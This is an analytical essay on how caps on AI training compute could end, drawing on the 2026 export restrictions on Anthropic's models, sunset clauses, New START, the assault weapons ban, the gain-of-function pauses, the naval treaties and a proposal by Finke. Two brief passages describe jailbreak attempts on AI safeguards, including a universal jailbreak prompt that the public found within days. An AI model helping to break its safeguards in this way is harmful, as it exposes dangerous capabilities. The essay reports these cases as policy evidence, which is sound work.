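Officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards that would expose its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Amazon had warned them, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It objected that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model from being released.

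Lutnick relied on two export powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the bureau to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Commerce had never used the first power before, according to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

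Both grounds were open to challenge. Customers use these models over the internet, and in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau treated remote use of software as not being an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person worldwide. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

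The restriction ended by negotiation while that lawsuit was still pending. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restriction. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restriction if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

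Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake because it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing and its newest products were offline. It therefore had a strong reason to settle quickly, and it had only one department to satisfy because one official controlled the restriction. A compute cap that a secretary could waive company by company would invite the same kind of bargaining. The parallel is limited, however, because the government had a specific complaint that Anthropic could address by changing how it ran two finished models. A developer that wants to exceed a compute cap would have to persuade officials about a model that does not exist yet.

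### Undoing an order, a rule or a statute

| Legal form | Who can end it | US example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| Letter to one company | The Commerce Secretary | Restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| Agency rule | The agency, through a new rule, or Congress and the president | AI Diffusion Rule | Unenforced after four months, still not repealed a year later |
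| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two thirds of each chamber over a veto | No federal AI training limit exists | Untested |

To repeal an ordinary rule, an agency usually has to go through notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule with its reasons. A court can strike down the repeal if those reasons are inadequate. The rulemaking process often takes a year or more, which gives the rule's supporters time to organise and companies some warning.

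Export rules are largely exempt from notice and comment, so Commerce could repeal the Diffusion Rule more easily than most agencies could repeal a compute cap. It still had not finished the repeal after a year, perhaps because the order not to enforce the rule had made repeal much less urgent.

Congress has a faster way to overturn recent rules. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days, counted by its own calendar, to pass a resolution of disapproval. Senate opponents of most other bills can demand 60 votes to end debate, but Bloomberg Government's *Senate Blocks Bid to Revive Automatic Work Permit Extensions* (2026) explains that these resolutions need only a simple majority and that the minority party can force a vote. The president must then sign the resolution, or Congress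 must override a veto.

A successful resolution cancels the rule and also bars the agency from issuing another in "substantially the same" form unless a later statute allows it. For a compute cap, this ban would matter more than the speed. Suppose an agency sets a cap in a president's last months, and the next Congress disapproves it with the new president's support. Even if the danger had become much clearer, a later administration could not restore the cap without an act of Congress. It could issue a different rule, but courts have hardly tested how different the rule must be to survive a lawsuit.

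The act is much less useful for keeping a limit in place. GAO's decision gives Congress grounds to disapprove the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the president, whose Commerce Department gave that order, would probably veto the resolution. Warren has sought a similar disapproval of another Commerce decision, a one-year suspension of expanded export controls, and her March 2026 resolution had reached the Senate calendar, according to wtfvote.us' *A joint resolution providing for congressional disapproval* (2026). The act would probably not have helped Anthropic either, since it exempts rules addressed to a single named party.

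Even the Senate's procedures depend on the current majority. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2025), an opponent accused the majority of planning to overrule the chamber's parliamentarian with 51 votes to get around the act's terms in a dispute over California.

A statute is the hardest of these forms to repeal. If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, Trump could not have removed it on his first day, and a repeal bill would normally have needed 60 votes to pass the Senate. But a statute with a sunset clause, such as the one in the proposed Great American AI Act, would expire without a repeal vote. A statute also protects only the terms it fixes itself, and the Sanders–Casar bill would leave later changes to the FLOP figure to a secretary.

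The choice between an executive order and a statute would matter more for a cap because more money would be at stake. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in idle chips would gain a lot from ending a cap, and if an executive order had imposed it, the developer would need to persuade only the president instead of a majority in each chamber of Congress. A cap might also attract defenders that a paperwork requirement never had, such as smaller developers who would benefit while the leaders could not pull further ahead. The 2025 reversals don't show which side would win, because both followed a change of party in the White House and neither rule had been in force long enough for anyone to build a business around it.

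An administration that could not repeal a statutory cap might still announce that it would not enforce the cap, and courts have generally been reluctant to order agencies to prosecute. Cautious exporters had a reason to keep complying with the Diffusion Rule, since a later administration could resume enforcing it. A developer might risk exceeding an unenforced cap. If it finished a training run before enforcement resumed, the government could fine it and perhaps block the model's release, but the developer's staff would already know how to train the next model.

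## Expiry of New START and of the US assault weapons ban

With a sunset clause, political deadlock ends a law instead of preserving it. Setting aside veto overrides, a permanent statute stays in force until the House, the Senate and the president all agree to repeal it, while a statute with a sunset clause ends unless all three agree to renew it. House leaders who won't schedule a vote, 41 senators who won't end debate, or a president who vetoes the bill can each block the repeal of a permanent cap or the renewal of an expiring one.

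An expiry date can make a cap much less likely to survive, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent 80% chance of favouring a cap. A permanent cap is in danger only if all three oppose it, which has a probability of 0.2^3, or 0.8%. An expiring cap survives only if all three support it, which has a probability of 0.8^3, or about 51%. Its chance of surviving three renewals in a row is about 13%.

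In practice, the House, Senate and president don't decide independently, since a party that wins one often wins the others. If all three always agreed, the sunset clause would make no difference on the day of the vote. It does the most damage under divided government, which the United States will have from January 2027. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, facing a Republican president. Those majorities could block a repeal, but the Senate Democrats would be four votes short of ending debate on a renewal.

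The comparison is a little unfair to sunset clauses, because legislators often accept a temporary limit when they would have refused a permanent one.

### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, put numerical caps on hardware and had a fixed end date. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, each country had seven years to get down to:

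- 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed.

The United States met the limits in September 2017 and Russia met them on the deadline, 5 February 2018. The two countries disputed what counted toward even these simple totals. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers and no longer counted them. Russia called this illegitimate and said it left the United States 101 above one of the limits, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Regulators and developers could similarly disagree about which computations belong to a training run.

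The treaty also left an overhang of stored warheads, which it didn't count. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads on each side, about 1,700 of them deployed. The deployed figure is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Each country therefore had more than 2,000 warheads in reserve and could deploy some without building anything new.

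New START was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The first Trump administration wanted a broader agreement that included China, and left office without settling on an extension. Joe Biden became president 16 days before the treaty was due to expire, and the United States and Russia extended it for the full five years with two days left. This didn't require a Senate vote because the treaty provided for the extension. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the limits might well have ended in 2021.

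With the extension option used, keeping the limits legally binding beyond February 2026 would have taken a new agreement, and a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Relations were also getting worse, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He still promised to respect the caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data, but both governments said they were still observing the caps.

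In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. This would have been much easier than a treaty, because Donald Trump only had to announce that he agreed. He never gave a firm answer. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said real arms control was impossible without China, which refuses to limit its much smaller arsenal. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's head of arms control, said afterwards that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. The administration had reasons for letting the limits lapse, but it never had to defend them in a vote or issue a notice of withdrawal.

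The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). The talks seem to have gone nowhere. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined a dialogue under current conditions and that Moscow saw no point in further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Each side blames the other. Russia's envoy in Geneva attributed the expiry to an American wish to be free to deploy stored warheads, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026),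 but that general statement set no numerical limit.

Outsiders know little about what either country has done with its forces since February. Without inspections or data exchanges, they rely on satellite images, budgets and official statements, so a modest increase could go unnoticed for some time. The lack of a visible build-up after ten months is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

American preparations are easier to trace. In July 2025, seven months before the expiry, Congress set aside $62 million to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines, which the Navy had disabled to meet the treaty's limits. The law did not let the Navy commit the money before March 2026. Because the treaty's end date was known, the government could budget for the period after the limits while still observing them. AI developers could likewise budget for data centers before a limit on training compute expires.

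The main difference between New START and a compute cap is the incentive to exceed the limit. The United States and Russia may each gain little from a few hundred more deployed warheads, and each can expect the other to match an increase. A larger training run may bring its developer customers and revenue even if competitors soon catch up. According to both governments, New START's limits held for nearly six years without inspections, but that is not a good reason to expect a compute cap to hold without them.

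### The assault weapons ban

The federal assault weapons ban is an example of a sunset clause in a law that restricted private companies. President Bill Clinton signed it on 13 September 1994 as part of a large crime bill. It prohibited the manufacture and sale to civilians of certain semi-automatic firearms, which fire one shot for each pull of the trigger and reload themselves. The law banned some models by name, and it banned others because they combined a detachable magazine with at least two military-style features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. It also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Owners could keep or sell the guns and magazines that already existed.

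The ten-year limit was a concession to get the ban through Congress. The House had approved the ban in May 1994 by only 216 votes to 214. Senator Dianne Feinstein, its main sponsor, accepted the sunset to win over hesitant colleagues, who could then tell gun owners that the ban was an experiment. The law also ordered a study of the ban's effects. Supporters preferred a ban that might be renewed to no ban, and they had reason to hope that voters would be used to it by 2004.

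Renewing the assault weapons ban had considerable support. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, and on 2 March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 for Feinstein's amendment to extend the ban for another ten years. She had attached it to a bill the gun lobby badly wanted, which would protect gun manufacturers from lawsuits, so that opponents of the ban would have to accept both or neither. The National Rifle Association turned against the bill once it included the amendment, and the Senate rejected it by 90 votes to 8.

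The House never voted on renewing the ban, which expired on 13 September 2004. The majority leader, Tom DeLay, had said in 2003 that the votes for renewal weren't there, and the Republican leadership didn't hold a vote to find out. We can't know how the House would have voted, but without a vote, members didn't have to take a public position a few weeks before an election. A year later Congress passed the protection from lawsuits without renewing the ban, so opponents of renewal lost little by waiting.

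Supporters of the ban had only modest evidence that it worked. The criminologist Christopher Koper assessed it for the Justice Department in 2004 and found that the banned guns' share of gun crime had fallen in the cities he studied. But those guns had only ever accounted for about 2% to 8% of gun crime, and the ban on large-capacity magazines had barely started to work because so many older ones remained. He expected a renewed ban to have a small effect at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably. A compute cap could be similarly hard to defend at renewal. If it worked, its main result would be that some harm hadn't happened, and its supporters would have to prove that to a second legislature.

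The largest early surge in production came before the ban took effect. Koper and Jeffrey Roth found that production of the targeted guns more than doubled in 1994 from its average over the previous five years, as companies hurried to make guns that would remain legal to own. Prices rose by about half during the debate and then fell back. While the ban was in force, companies removed a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor and kept selling otherwise very similar rifles, so the ban did not simply hold back supply until it expired.

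Production and imports of AR- and AK-type rifles for the American market did not jump in the first year after the ban expired, according to estimates from the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the industry's trade association. They totaled roughly 300,000 in both 2004 and 2005, then rose to about half a million in 2007 and a million in 2009, after Barack Obama's election made buyers fear a new ban. The estimates include the modified rifles that were legal throughout, so they don't isolate the banned models, but they suggest that the ban's expiry initially had less effect than later changes in demand.

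This is weak evidence against a jump in training compute when a cap expires. Manufacturers could make close substitutes throughout the gun ban, so there was little unmet demand when it ended in 2004. A developer limited to 10^25 FLOP could not make a 10^27 FLOP run legal by changing a minor feature, although better algorithms might partly make up for the missing compute. The rush before the ban in 1994 may be a better parallel. If legislators debate a cap for months, developers have a reason to start their largest runs before it takes effect, particularly if the law lets them keep models that already exist.

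California, New York and a few other states had their own assault weapons bans, which remained in force after the federal ban ended. State limits on training compute could similarly remain in force after a national cap ended, if states had already passed them and federal law allowed them to stand.

### A gun law that Congress keeps renewing

Some laws with sunset clauses last for decades. The Undetectable Firearms Act of 1988 bans guns that can pass through a metal detector without setting it off. It was due to expire after ten years, but Congress renewed it in 1998, 2003, 2013 and 2024. The Senate agreed to the 2013 renewal without a recorded vote on 9 December, the day the law would have lapsed.

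The law survives because hardly anyone loses money by it. Few companies wanted to sell such guns, and police and airport security clearly benefit from the ban. The gun lobby did not fight a simple renewal, but it opposed changes that would have made the law stricter, and Congress left those out. The assault weapons ban, in contrast, banned products that manufacturers sold in large numbers and that many owners cared about.

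On this comparison, a compute cap is much closer to the law that expired, because it would restrain some of the richest companies in the country while its benefit would be spread over everyone. Even low costs and industry support don't guarantee renewal. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, yet objections to a government cybersecurity agency have helped delay its long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

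### The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act would have added a sunset clause to federal AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text for comment before formal introduction. The draft would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models to publish safety plans and pay licensed auditors to check them every six months. It would also bar states from regulating how developers build models. Both the company requirements and the ban on state regulation would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

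The time limit was mainly a concession to critics of the freeze. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, Obernolte and Trahan hoped to make a moratorium politically workable by cutting it to three years and pairing it with duties on developers. The sunset in the AI draft was meant to reassure people who feared there would be too few restrictions, whereas Feinstein had used one to reassure people who disliked a restriction on companies.

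It didn't reassure many of them. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, a former congressman and head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would almost certainly use the provision to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The lawmakers expected AI to change a great deal during even a temporary freeze.

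The case for an expiry date is stronger for the audit duties. Auditing frontier models is a young profession, and the revenue and compute figures in any such law will soon be out of date. A deadline makes Congress review them instead of leaving a poor rule in place for decades. But training compute would grow 125-fold in three years at the current rate, so the duties could lapse just as the models they cover become much more dangerous. Congress could let this happen simply because it was busy.

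Giving both halves of the bargain the same expiry date might have helped. Technology companies want a single national standard, so they would have had a reason to ask for renewal and might have accepted the audits in exchange. But Congress could also have renewed only one half. Supporters of strict state laws might have preferred to let everything expire, because federal law displaces state laws without repealing them, and states can usually enforce them again once the federal provision ends. Linking measures also carries the risk that both fail, as happened in 2004 with the renewal of the assault weapons ban and the bill linked to it.

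The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills, and the clause seems to have been left out. They introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The official summary of its nine sections, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), includes no expiry date for the duties or the pre-emption. Instead, the bill addresses ageing thresholds by letting a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower them.

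Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on H.R. 9925 in November and a combined floor vote in December, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, H.R. 9925 will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

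H.R. 9925 would put short time limits on one power that could stop training. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), limits a provisional order to 45 days and bars the secretary from issuing a second one on the same facts. A final order would lapse after 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new written finding of danger based on current facts.

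Stopping a training run for three years in this way would take about a dozen renewals. That is easier than a dozen votes in Congress because the secretary alone decides, but the secretary could also end the suspension by letting a single deadline pass.

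## Limits that end when a condition is met

A limit with an end condition stays in force until someone finds that a stated event has happened. Like a permanent statute, it survives deadlock, but opponents can end it by obtaining that finding instead of winning a vote. This may be much easier if a single official or agency makes the finding.

A limit on training compute can be set to end once a safeguard exists, such as a proven safety method or a working regulator, or once another state has exceeded the limit or refused to accept one. If the first kind of condition works as intended, the limit ends when the danger has fallen. The second kind ends the limit when the danger has probably risen, because a second developer is now racing the first. Governments accept such conditions because they might otherwise not agree to a limit at all.

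### The pause on gain-of-function funding

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments, in which researchers make a pathogen more dangerous to study the threat it could pose. The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Privately funded laboratories could continue such experiments.

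The government said the pause would last until a broad review had led to a new policy. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for recommendations. The board commissioned a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages and held two symposia at the National Academies, according to *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, an article from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service. The board issued its report in 2016.

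Eleven days before President Obama left office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replaced this loose condition with a precise one. Under its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), an agency that adopted a suitable review process would have "satisfied the requirements for lifting that agency's moratorium". Reviewers would apply eight principles, including that the science was sound, the benefits justified the risks, and no safer method could answer the question equally well. The guidance did not bind agencies, and it only encouraged them to keep reviewers independent of the office that wanted to fund the work.

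The Department of Health and Human Services issued its own framework on 19 December 2017. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of the department that funds most medical research, ended the pause the same day (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017), before anyone had seen the framework applied to a project.

Tom Inglesby, who directed the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see whether the framework worked before the pause ended. The government had set the pause to end once a review process existed, a condition that a department could meet by publishing a six-page document. Inglesby also found few details on how reviewers would weigh risks against benefits or judge a laboratory's competence.

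Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the framework a small step forward but saw a loophole in its rule about safer methods. A research group could always pass by framing its question so narrowly that only the dangerous experiment could answer it. Similarly, if a regulator allowed large training runs only where no smaller run would serve the purpose, a developer could pass by defining the purpose as learning what a model of that size can do.

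In the government's defence, it imposed the pause to gain time to develop a policy, and it produced one. Nobody can tell whether a review process works until it has projects to review. Each paused project had to pass the new review before it could resume, so the government didn't release everything at once, though it could have released a few projects first and published how the reviews went. NIH later reported that the review group had considered two proposals, which is too few to show whether the process was strict.

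Restrictions returned in 2025. A revised oversight policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect on 6 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and replace the policy within 120 days. In the order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accused the previous administration of insufficient oversight. Much like the old pause, the new one would last until the government had developed and implemented a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy", according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025).

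The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, permanently prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous category of research. Research that might fall into that category can receive funding after a single independent body reviews it. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Some infectious disease experts object that the policy could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

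Under the new policy, the 2025 suspension remains until agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review mechanisms exist. This condition is stricter than the 2017 one, though it still doesn't require anyone to show that the reviews work. Slow administration also prolongs the suspension, even if no one intends it to.

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has the same kind of condition. It would end when a department was fully staffed and had safety rules in place. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by appointing staff quickly and issuing minimal rules. If Congress refused to fund the department, the pause would continue indefinitely, even if the members who refused opposed AI regulation. Neither outcome would depend on how dangerous the models were.

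### The escalator clause in the naval treaties

The best-known example of a limit that loosens when a rival builds more comes from the treaties that restricted warships between the world wars. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of each fleet and limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and guns of at most 16 inches. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended limits to smaller warships and introduced an escalator clause. If shipbuilding by a country outside those limits materially affected a party's security, that party could exceed its quota after notifying the others, who could then raise theirs in proportion.

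Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it withdrew from the next conference in January 1936. The Second London Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed that March, dropped the caps on total tonnage but kept the limits on individual ships. In this respect it was similar to a cap on single training runs, which does not limit how many chips a developer may own.

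The 1936 London Naval Treaty had two conditions that depended on what rival countries did, and one of them took effect without anyone having to make a judgement. The treaty cut the maximum gun size to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the cut by 1 April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit went back up. Britain had already committed to 14-inch guns for its new battleships and kept them, while the United States changed its design to carry 16-inch guns.

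The other condition was set by a new escalator clause, Article 25, which applied if a ship above the limits was "authorised, constructed or acquired by a Power not a party" to the treaty. Each party could then exceed the limits as far as it considered necessary for its own security. A party doing so had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and all the parties had to consult and try to keep the departures small. After three months, each was free to go ahead unless they had agreed otherwise.

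By early 1938 the three governments had heard reports that Japan was building battleships well above 35,000 tons. In February they asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and Japan refused. They treated the refusal as sufficient grounds to invoke the clause, and did so at the end of March. On 30 June they signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain said it would keep to 40,000 tons for the time being.

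The reports were right but understated the problem. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* in great secrecy in November 1937. The ship would displace about 64,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns, far exceeding even the raised limit it had prompted. The new limit reflected what the American and British navies wanted to build more than what Japan was building.

The clause prevented an abrupt collapse. The parties agreed to raise the battleship limit by 29% and published the terms, whereas a treaty without such a clause might have ended. The three months of consultation also gave Britain a chance to argue for smaller ships. But the clause provided no way to lower the limit again if the threat passed, and the raised limit didn't last long. The parties suspended the treaty after war began in September 1939. The United States started its first 45,000-ton battleship the following year, when no treaty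 required it to stay within that limit.

Each party decided for itself whether its security required it to depart from the limits, and poor information could lead it to err in either direction. Japan's silence was enough to trigger the clause, and would have been even if the reports had been wrong. Meanwhile, Italy and Germany were building battleships of more than 40,000 tons that they declared as 35,000, but nobody could invoke the clause over the excess because nobody had detected it.

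A large training run is probably easier to hide than a battleship, and it takes much less time. Battleships took years to build, so a three-month delay did a navy little harm. A rival with a million chips could start and finish a run of 10^27 FLOP while the parties to an AI treaty were still consulting. An escalator clause for compute would have to take effect faster or be triggered by an earlier event, such as the construction of a large data center.

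### Choosing a condition for an AI agreement

Most proposals to limit AI development contain far more about the restrictions than about how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, examines the ending in detail. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the compute used to train a model, and that a few countries outside the agreement have much weaker but not negligible AI programmes. In this scenario, no party can switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations. Meeting a "relaxation condition" raises the cap, and meeting a "termination condition" ends the agreement for good. Finke expects a series of gradual increases in the cap.

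None of the earlier agreements surveyed names an achievement that would end the whole treaty. They cover nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and include START, the Washington treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Their exit terms mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the aim has been met. Several let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have threatened its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing terrorists and rogue states rather than any breach by Russia. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

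The survey leaves out the 1936 London treaty, the closest precedent for a condition that changes a numerical limit. The treaty would have been useful to Finke because the 1938 protocol is a real example of the gradual relaxation he has in mind.

Finke proposes four criteria for a good condition. It should be accurate, meaning that it is met when the risks have been dealt with, even though companies will work hard to meet it on paper and other people may try to keep the agreement going after it has served its purpose. It should be verifiable, so that everyone can tell whether it has been met. It should preserve sovereignty by giving a government that changes its mind about AI a plausible way out. Finally, it should have a precedent, meaning that a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

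He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on what he assumes governments believe. If they see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, they will accept intrusive and unfamiliar terms. If they also expect large economic benefits, they will want the cap lifted as soon as that is safe. A government less worried about catastrophe would probably put sovereignty first.

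Finke grades seven options, by judgement and not by any formula. The columns follow his ranking of the criteria:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
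| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, job losses and other effects of AI. A council of experts could judge it, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept. The council could instead be given a list of specific problems and check whether they have been solved, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output, or giving a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers.

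One of his examples shows how easily a test can mislead. Developers of a safeguard paid testers to find a single prompt that would get harmful answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded in 3,000 hours of testing. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. If an agreement had made the first test its condition for raising the cap, governments would have raised it even though the safeguard could be broken.

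The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. Finke himself points out that models trained under a cap would be weaker than those developers could build afterwards, so a few years without incidents would be little evidence about the stronger models. He also warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a condition that required no incidents might never be met.

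A cap on training compute could end when governments set up a global AI project to manage development together, but the project would still have to decide when it was safe to go further. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the cap could end, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for another two or let it end. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to researching the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke puts the limits first and the conditions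 for lifting them later because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

A good argument for waiting is that nobody can yet say what would make a much larger training run safe, and five years under a cap would give researchers a chance to find out. But Finke could not grade this option on accuracy, his most important criterion, because the conditions don't exist yet.

The recommendation also depends heavily on what happens if the parties disagree. An extension would need their consent, so a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and wait, as if the agreement were a law with a sunset clause. If the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, five years of missed growth comes to a factor of 3,125. Recovering half of that growth at once, measured on a log scale, would mean a jump of about 56-fold. Finke recognises that companies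 confident that the cap would expire could prepare for it, and he suggests that the restrictions might have to cover those preparations too. A safer default would keep the cap in place until the parties agreed on conditions, but some governments would then refuse to sign.

Finke would also let a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The case that worries him most is a rival country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the capped training runs and starting to build a data center for them. He chose four months because the fastest frontier facility so far took about that long to build, so the parties could leave in time to stay ahead. If construction got faster, the notice period would have to shrink. Finke would omit the clause if every country capable of frontier AI had signed, partly because he regards the Washington treaty as fairly successful.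 That treaty is weak support for omitting it, since it also let any party end it with two years' notice, and Japan did so.

### Public support and foreign compliance

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that such AI could be developed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The second condition concerns consent more than safety, since voters could reasonably reject a technology that scientists considered safe, for example because it would take their jobs.

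The statement is a short public appeal that doesn't specify who decides whether its conditions have been met. A law based on it would have to settle which scientists counted, how many had to agree, and whether to measure public support by opinion poll, referendum or legislative vote. These details would determine how easily someone could game the conditions, because AI companies employ or fund many of the relevant experts and a change in a poll's wording can shift its result. The statement also describes no intermediate steps, so a government that copied it literally might lift the whole ban at once.

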